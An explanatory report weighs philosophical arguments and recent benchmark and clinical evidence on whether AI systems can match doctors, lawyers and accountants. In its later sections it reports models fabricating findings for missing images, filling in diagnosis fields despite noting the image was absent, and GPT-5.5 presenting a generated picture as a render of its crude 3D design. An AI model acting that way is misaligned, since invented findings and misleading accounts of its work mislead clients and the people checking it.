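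We may not need to settle whether the system understands to decide whether it can replace professional judgement. Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are good, and he places no limit on how well such a machine could perform. If he is right, a system might prescribe perfectly without understanding anything, so his argument alone gives a patient no reason to expect worse treatment.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, did argue that performance would suffer. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Novices follow rules, but experts mostly rely on long experience to see what a situation calls for, much as a driver slows down without working out the speed. If that is right, engineers who ask experts for their rules get a beginner's rules, and a program built from those rules will never be better than competent.

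Dreyfus and the Susskinds both hold that experts can't put their skill into rules. Dreyfus concluded that the rule-based programs of the time would fall short, while the Susskinds concluded that machines would have to match experts by another method. Deep Blue and the skin lesion classifier support the Susskinds, at least for tasks with a clear answer. Dreyfus also thought that people find some facts relevant and ignore others because they have bodies, needs and a life among other people. That part of his argument is harder to dismiss and is relevant to the broken leg case, but language models now quite often avoid the failures it predicts.

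### Decisions that machines should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on different grounds. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do some things even if they can. He recalled McCarthy asking him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answering "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a judge draws on the experience of having lived a human life, and a defendant is entitled to a judge who has that experience.

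In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between "reckoning" and "judgement". Reckoning is the calculation that current systems do, which can be extremely powerful. Judgement requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about. Someone with judgement cares whether the record matches the actual patient and will reject a neat answer that doesn't fit. Smith worried that people would give reckoning systems work that needs judgement, or would start to reason like the machines themselves, but he did not claim that no machine could ever have judgement.

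In *Automating the Professions*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale accuses the Susskinds of confusing a professional's role with the delivery of expertise. Professionals have to deal with conflicts of values that no formula resolves, such as whether to extend a patient's life or protect the quality of the time that remains. He also asks whether an insurer may make someone travel 25 miles to see a gastroenterologist, or 50. No amount of data can answer this, because people disagree about what they owe one another.

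Pasquale makes the same point about medicine in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. An algorithm looks for the best way to reach a given goal, but a patient with a slightly aching joint might take a drug, try physiotherapy or learn to live with it. Patients, insurers and doctors can reasonably define success differently. He notes that even a single condition can have several sets of written guidelines, with at least five for congestive heart failure.

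Pasquale expected unusual facts and open-ended laws to remain too difficult for machines, but current language models can at least discuss both at length. His point about values is stronger, but it doesn't obviously favour the professional. A doctor can impose their own preferences on a patient without noticing, while software could lay out the options and let the patient choose. The Susskinds would add that most people can't get first-rate professional advice at all. A lawyer's careful weighing of a client's interests is little help to someone who can't get a lawyer.

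### Three claims about understanding

These arguments support three separate claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

One claim, made by McCarthy and Dreyfus, is that understanding predicts reliability in new cases. A doctor who knows why ramipril lowers blood pressure can work out how to treat a combination of illnesses that no textbook mentions. A system that has only matched patterns may do well until the patterns change, or may have relied on a shortcut all along. This claim is empirical, so we can test it by giving systems unfamiliar cases and counting the errors. If a system passes enough such tests, whether it "really" understands no longer matters for this purpose. Choosing the tests is difficult, though, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a case may be new.

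Another claim is that a system needs understanding to give reasons. Pasquale objects to anyone losing benefits or going to jail "simply because a computer said yes or no", and most people would agree. But a request for reasons can be a request for a justification or for an account of how the decision was made. A justification shows that the decision fits the facts and the rules, and a claimant can check it against the file whether a person or a system wrote it. An account of how the decision was made is harder to get, and people are not reliable sources of it either. A doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis may cite experience or give a tidy reason that occurred to them afterwards. A sound justification is most of what a claimant needs to appeal against a refused benefit, but it isn't enough to work out whether the system will make the same mistake again.

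The remaining claim is that clients are owed a decision by someone who understands them. Weizenbaum held this view about judges, and test results can't refute it. You can find out whether you share it by imagining a system that is plainly more reliable than any professional and explains its decisions well. If you would still object to its deciding, your objection isn't about errors. Few people would object to its renewing a ramipril prescription, but many would object to its deciding whether to turn off a relative's life support. The Susskinds themselves ask whether we would be comfortable with that, or with a machine passing life sentences. Legal responsibility is related, but a law could make a company answer for its software even if no one had understood the client.

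So the answer depends on the task. When the outcome is clear and easy to measure, only reliability is likely to matter much. The more a decision depends on what someone values, the more the other two claims matter.

### Potemkin understanding

Everyone discussed so far has more or less assumed that the machines don't understand, but for current systems that assumption needs evidence. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most careful evidence in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They began by asking why exams can test people's understanding.

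An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions will expose the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept labels each relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of these items such that any interpretation a person might hold that labels the whole set correctly must be the correct interpretation. A person who gets the keystone right has therefore understood the concept. A language model might misunderstand in ways that no person would, so it could label the entire keystone correctly and still get other items wrong. The researchers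 call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. If it is common, passing a medical exam is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to recognise examples of each concept, write their own, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. Their definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They were also wrong in about 28% of the recognition tasks, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. In one exchange, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the line didn't rhyme.

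The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in roughly a third of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2%. But in another check, where models marked answers to questions they had written themselves, o3-mini got about a third of the marks wrong.

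The main weakness is that no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make, and some are convincing. But many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a stranger's account of an argument, and the psychology examples were that kind of material, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The models also all date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates are weak evidence about systems in use now. The reasoning about exams doesn't depend on those rates, and it applies to any model whose mistakes differ from people's.

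### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics now provides strong evidence on the other side. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

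It is hard to see how a system with only a facade of understanding could do this. A proof applies definitions repeatedly, in combinations that nobody has written down before. If a model misapplied a concept 28% of the time, independently at each step, its chance of completing even 20 steps without an error would be about one in 700. The system also had no existing answer to copy. Searle could still deny that it understands anything. But if understanding means being able to use a concept correctly in a new situation, these systems understand a good deal of mathematics, and "it doesn't understand" is no longer a safe premise for an argument about what AI can do.

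The proofs are weaker evidence about reliability. Mathematicians can let a system make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes the check, and the 999 failures waste only computing time. A system that renews prescriptions has one attempt per patient, and there is no equivalent of Lean to reject a bad renewal before the patient takes the tablets.

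## How do current systems compare with professionals?

In several recent blind tests, experts rated an AI system's work as equal to or better than a professional's. Most of those tests supplied the facts and required a diagnosis or a document. Even the best models usually fell short when the task was a whole project or came from an employer's own workload.

### Exam questions and published cases

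Exam questions are no longer very informative, because leading models get most of them right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2023, people with doctorates scored 65% on a set of graduate science questions in their own fields, while the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had overtaken them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that includes law, medicine and accounting, leading models score above 90%. About 6.5% of its questions have errors in the answer key, so the test can measure little further improvement.

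Diagnostic cases are harder than multiple-choice questions because there are no options to choose from. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that coordinates language models, attempted 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences, which are detailed accounts of patients whose illness was hard to identify. It diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%.

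That gap is enormous, but the physicians were tested under odd conditions. As Margondai and colleagues point out, they were generalists, and they were not allowed to use a search engine or consult a colleague. In practice, a generalist with a patient like this would do both and then probably refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians compared with MYCIN had their textbooks. Some of the gap would surely have remained if the generalists had had references too, but we can't tell how much. The 20% figure is better evidence of how many rare diseases a generalist can recognise unaided than of how often patients with those diseases get the right diagnosis.

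The journal also chooses cases because they are unusual. Almost none are common complaints such as an ordinary cough, so they can't show whether a system recognises these, which is most of what a generalist needs to do.

### Patient actors

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questions patients in a text chat. Google first tested it on actors trained to play patients, as in medical students' practical exams. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to that of primary care doctors, and in some respects better, both in first consultations and over several visits. In another simulation, AMIE took the history and passed its diagnoses and plan to a supervising doctor, and did this better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants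 and primary care doctors.

Actors playing patients make the comparison fair because AI systems and clinicians all meet the same patient. But the actors follow a script, and its writer has already decided which facts matter. Real patients can be anxious, vague or slow to mention the main problem.

### Real patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues then tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. A hundred adults with urgent care appointments described their problems to AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked questions, summarised the answers so the patient could correct them, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every chat through screen sharing and could stop it. All but two of the patients then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner as planned. The two missed their appointments, which left 98 cases.

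Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined a final diagnosis from each patient's record. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases and first in 55.

To compare AMIE with the clinic's own staff, the researchers put both sets of treatment plans into the same format and cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length. Panels of three physicians rated them without being told the source, which they guessed correctly in 59% of cases, not much better than chance. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and more cost-effective.

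AMIE's test was much more demanding than MYCIN's, because AMIE had no written summary and had to find out what was wrong by asking questions. It mostly did this well. Raters thought the medical history it took was inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one.

The clinicians' work was not independent of AMIE's, though, because they received its transcript, including its list of diagnoses, before they saw the patient. They returned surveys for 60 visits and had read the transcript before 44 of them. In 57% of those 44, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. Reading the transcript may have improved their work, which would make AMIE's result more impressive than it looks, but they may also have picked up its mistakes, which would make the two sides look more alike than they really were.

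In 52 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the record often contained only a clinician's conclusion, perhaps reached after reading AMIE's list. For those patients, the 90% partly measures how often AMIE agreed with clinicians. Somewhat reassuringly, AMIE's accuracy stayed high in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

The supervising physicians didn't have to stop any of the hundred chats with AMIE. They added something on three occasions, once to correct its statement that a past operation was still to come. However, a hundred chats are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. Even if one chat in 33 needed to be stopped, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a hundred.

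The patients were also easier than a clinic's usual mix. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Two people had to leave the study during the chat because one wanted to discuss a concern about pregnancy and the other a concern about mental health. As in the ramipril case, the recorded request did not show the real problem.

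AMIE's diagnoses for these patients were about as good as those of the clinicians who saw them, though a sample of 98 could have been too small to detect a modest difference in either direction. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models, which are well behind Google's current ones, so a repeat of the study with current models might well favour the system more.

### Law and consulting

The best-known figures on AI in law are counts of its errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a database of about 2,300 incidents of AI hallucination in legal documents, such as references to court cases that do not exist. That total is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many documents lawyers and litigants have written with AI. In a sample of 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts, the share that detection software flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. With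 growth this fast, the number of incidents could rise even if the tools were becoming more reliable.

Tests from around 2024 found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Those rates are weak evidence about current products because of their age. They also come without a comparable error rate for lawyers, who misread cases and miss relevant ones too, so a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time could be better or worse than a junior associate. Williams adds that existing studies of legal AI do not grade how serious the errors are or measure how easily a reader would notice them.

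APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, is closer to a lawyer's daily work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes its 480 tasks, which come from corporate lawyers, management consultants and investment bankers. In one, the model has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European law. It gets a folder with information about the breach and the law, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe, so it has to work out what is relevant. In one of the consulting tasks, the model has to identify which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for digital training.

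The tasks take an expert about two hours on average, and another AI model marks the answers against a list of facts they should contain. In February 2026 the best score was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The designers had revised tasks to make them harder for models, which may partly explain the low score. There is no score for professionals, so we can't say how far behind a lawyer or consultant the model was.

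### Finished work, judged blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers and accountants. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that a professional made in response. An expert takes about seven hours on average to complete a task.

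For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and the professional, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

When OpenAI launched GDPval in 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. That model was Claude Opus 4.1. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%, according to Brand and Burnham.

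Because ties count in the model's favour, a model equal to the experts would score above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, each side would win 43% and the model would score 57%. The launch result was below parity and the February result was well above it, so models passed expert level on this test within months.

The graders were partly rewarding presentation. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files had stray black squares until a prompt told it to check its formatting and correctness. With the prompt, graders preferred its work about five percentage points more often. Clients care about presentation too, but a tidier report doesn't necessarily contain better advice. The graders also agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons.

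In a win rate, a slightly thin report and a dangerous one count equally as losses. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked additional experts to sort GPT-5's losses by severity. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly six comparisons in ten, so between one and two of every hundred products were catastrophic. That rate would be a serious problem for a system acting alone. But the researchers did not grade the professionals' work this way, so the human rate is unknown, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

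GDPval's tasks are also unusually well specified, with requests that explain what is wanted and usually where to find the data. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out such details, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. This was a small test of what Schon called framing, and it suggests that the main scores depend partly on someone else having framed the tasks.

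### Whole freelance projects

AI systems compare much less favorably with professionals in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each project, although half the projects took less than 11.5 hours.

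The AI system receives the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client ordered. Human evaluators decide whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. They use the freelancer's version as their reference, so unlike GDPval's, the comparison is not blind, but the evaluators agree with each other more than 94% of the time.

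When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best score had risen sixfold in less than a year, but the best system still failed on about five projects in six.

One of the failures was a bathroom redesign for which the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture, but had made it with an image generator. The three-dimensional model it supposedly showed was crude and misshapen.

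An evaluator has to open the design file to discover this, and AI judges often don't open it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then reported a success rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, nearly three times the true figure, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. Claims that a system matches professionals are therefore much weaker when another AI system graded the work, at least for work of this kind.

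### Why are the two scores so far apart?

In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham compared the two tests and found that they differ in several ways.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of tasks** | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for models | Mostly freelancers' past projects |
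| **Typical product** | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers | Designs, 3D models, video |
| **Average human time** | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| **Judge** | Experts, blind | AI with a checklist | People, against the freelancer's version |
| **Best score, February 2026** | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The type of product probably explains most of the gap. Models are much better at text than at video, sound or three-dimensional design, which make up much of the Remote Labor Index because its evaluators need to be able to see or hear the result. Very little of the index resembles legal advice or medicine, so a model that can't animate an advertisement may still be able to draft a contract.

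Brand and Burnham also point to the longer hours the tasks take. In GDPval, models win less often on tasks that take people longer. But the Center for AI Safety later found no such decline in the Remote Labor Index, where models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes. Task length alone therefore doesn't explain much.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index presumably came from changes in the testing conditions rather than from better models. In the first round, models had one hour and lacked much of the software they needed. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts.

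GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also define success differently. GDPval's graders choose the better of two products, so good analysis can make up for a clumsy paragraph. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, where the client needs the whole order and one broken file can make the rest useless. Professional work is often more like the freelance projects, since one invented figure makes a tax return unacceptable. Nobody has tested a second set of freelancers on the same projects, but they would not match the original work every time either, so the human score to beat is below 100%.

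For questions about doctors, lawyers or accountants, GDPval has more relevant tasks, while the Remote Labor Index arguably has a more relevant standard. Both benchmarks give the system all the information it needs and do not let it ask the client questions.

### The newest models at one employer

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch held them to the standard it expects of its staff.

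*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading systems in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two successors named in its title, which have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

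These results are consistent with a score of 65%. Someone who meets two-thirds of a task's requirements usually leaves work for a colleague to finish, and sometimes the colleague would have been quicker starting again. Eleven tasks at a single organisation are a small sample, and Epoch's staff were judging whether a machine could do jobs like their own. But the test includes the search for context that GDPval leaves out, and it used the strongest public models, so it gives good reason to doubt that winning GDPval comparisons means a model can take over a job.

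### What "matches experts" has meant in each profession

In consulting, performing like a human expert has meant producing an analysis or report that other professionals prefer, once someone has stated the client's problem. GDPval's overall results support the claim that AI systems can do this for this general type of work. APEX-Agents more closely imitates a consultant's cluttered files, but its 30% score can't show whether models are better than, worse than or equal to consultants.

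In accounting, the claim rests on similar exercises. One of GDPval's tasks for accountants and auditors covers the profits and losses of a concert tour. GDPval's experts graded 220 tasks, only five from each occupation, so its result for accountants depends heavily on which five were included. More recent work with the same tasks does not always use expert graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for example, had an AI model compare the system's work on the concert tour with the accountant's. Preparing accounts is also a different job from auditing them. Auditing takes the skill to be suspicious of figures even when they add up, as they did for the trainee in the Financial Reporting Council's example.

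GDPval also has only five graded tasks for lawyers, and its 74% is an average over all 44 occupations. A lawyer's work has to withstand scrutiny from an opponent. A grader might reasonably prefer a model's memo for its clarity and structure, but if one of the cases it cites doesn't exist, a court may penalise the lawyer who filed it. Blind preference is therefore a less complete measure in law than in most office work, and would be more informative alongside error rates for both lawyers and current tools on the same questions.

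In medicine, where the evidence is strongest, "matches experts" has meant outperforming unaided generalists on rare diseases and suggesting diagnoses for screened patients about as well as the clinicians who treated them. AMIE also did part of what this report calls professional judgement, since it chose which questions to ask and identified missing information. But it did not examine patients or prescribe treatment. Raters judged its treatment plans to be as safe as the clinicians', but the plans were kept in a research file and never shown to the patients or their clinicians.

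## Why can a system that passes expert tests fail in practice?

A test result applies only to cases like those in the test, and ordinary work includes unscreened patients and unclear requests. Some of the best-documented failures come from old systems, so how much each kind of failure still matters depends on whether newer models have reduced it.

### Shortcuts

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, whose workings are hard to read. A simpler program, trained on the same kind of data, produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die, but asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule matched the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients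 straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Asthma was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but isn't a sound basis for it. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those asthmatic patients had received intensive care too. If hospitals had used the model to send asthmatic patients home, they would have removed the care that made its predictions accurate. The researchers knew how to correct the network for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned, perhaps something similar about pregnant women, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

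Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well a model could predict pneumonia from a shortcut, the hospital system a chest X-ray came from. They trained a network on images from two hospital systems. Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34% of the images from one and 1% of those from the other, and a network could identify an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ranking images by hospital system alone scored 0.86. The trained network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two systems but only 0.82 on images from a third. When trained on samples with equal pneumonia rates at the two systems,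 it did about as well at the third system as at the first two.

Shortcuts still inflate test scores. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the text of a public set of chest X-ray questions. On questions it had not seen before, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, using only clues in the text. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a group of open models averaged 63% on medical image questions with the images and 54% without them.

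The most recent test is *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026), which covered nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The models gave the right answer on 83% to 89% of images that contained a lesion, such as a polyp or tumour. The researchers then digitally erased the lesions and filled the gaps to match their surroundings. The models still reported a finding in 41% to 62% of the edited images.

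Two specialists looked at 36 of the erasures and accepted only 20 as free of the finding. The models still reported the finding in those 20 images 43% of the time. That figure is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that the models often respond to what usually surrounds a lesion rather than to the lesion. Training on such edited images can help. A small model that Gurram and colleagues trained this way reported only 10% of erased lesions and still found 85% of the real ones, but it did no better than the model they had started from on unedited colonoscopy images.

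### New hospitals and new rules

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from outside researchers and found an AUC of 0.65. At the University of Michigan, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. In a separate study of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

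Distribution shift caused only part of that gap. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. To that extent, its predictions reflected what doctors already thought.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across four US health systems and about 227,000 hospital visits. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better, but each site had first tuned it on its own past patients, so the result doesn't show that it would work at a hospital that skipped this step. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could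 miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. Even with thresholds set locally, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

General language models don't depend on one hospital's records in this way, but the rules they must apply differ between countries and change over time. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested models on current Australian clinical policy, with and without the text of the relevant rule. In 5.5% of 3,042 model-question pairs, the answer was marked wrong both times, in some cases perhaps only because its wording differed from the answer key. Giving a model the current rule therefore seems to solve much of the problem, as long as the retrieval software finds that rule.

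### When the familiar answer is wrong

Many medical exam questions follow patterns that appear thousands of times in textbooks and practice papers. A model could learn to pick the option that usually goes with a pattern without working through the case. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 questions. The medicine hadn't changed, so a model that had worked through the case should still have chosen correctly.

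| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 | 81% | 43% |

People also find such questions harder, which makes these drops less damning. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) cites earlier research in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models in the table trained to reason at length, both had smaller drops than the students. The comparison does less to explain the older models' drops.

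*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but who has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66% on the full set, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The gap is weak evidence about ordinary patients because the researchers designed the questions to make models fail. Most of the models also dated from 2024.

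*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) changed the patient's story instead of the answer options. It gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models emotional accounts, or patients who denied drinking when their laboratory results showed liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5's score on the study's own index fell by 39% when the story was emotional. However, all four models were still good at recognising the most urgent problem, and changed their answers on this only about 5% of the time. Models that reason at length seem to be much less sensitive to wording, but they are still affected by it. Current models are newer than those tested, so they may do better still.

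### Facts that nobody supplied

Exam questions come with the relevant facts, but the record in the ramipril case had no recent blood pressure reading. A system can fail on such a case by not noticing the gap or by inventing information to fill it.

Asadi and colleagues asked AI models about medical and other images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing image, its common answers included heart attack and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model could therefore still diagnose cancer.

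There has been some progress since. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the scans with a plain grey image, none of their nine models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. But a blank picture is easier to detect than one missing measurement in a long record, and these models were allowed to ask. Whether a missing fact causes harm now probably depends as much on the design of the whole system as on the model, because a model that must return "renew" or "refuse" can't ask when someone last measured the patient's blood pressure.

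### When members of the public ask

Most clients, unlike professionals, don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In autumn 2024 they gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

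When the models received the full description directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without a model, and they were no better at choosing what to do.

The losses came in two stages. First, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because they lacked information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important facts, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, people often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at choosing between them.

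The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, and frightened patients might do better or worse. The models tested are now out of date, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users. AMIE usually found the right diagnosis by questioning real patients, which gives some reason for optimism about the first stage. But that result is no evidence about the second stage, because it doesn't measure what patients understood or did next. If clients will act on the advice alone, a test should measure what they do. Simulated patients are a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patient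 identified a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

### Wrong answers that read like right ones

Language models' inventions can be hard to spot. In answer to a question by Kim and colleagues about a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff, which does not exist. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) identified 14 answers that used non-existent medical terms. Human markers rejected most of these, while AI graders tended to accept any answer that contained the expected information, whatever else it contained. Lawyers have also had trouble spotting invented court cases.

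Fabrication would do less harm if models were well calibrated, because a system could then escalate low-confidence cases. Kim and colleagues estimated confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and checking how often the answers agreed. Larger models were generally better calibrated than small ones, but even the best models were overconfident.

Newer models sometimes note that an input is missing and then answer as if they had it. *Hearsay* (2026) asked models to fill in a form with a diagnosis without giving them an image. In one set of conditions, 66% of Claude's fabrications included text acknowledging the missing image, yet Claude still filled in the diagnosis field. A doctor reading the text would notice this, but software that reads only the diagnosis field would miss it, so the failure is worse when a model replaces a doctor than when it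 assists one.

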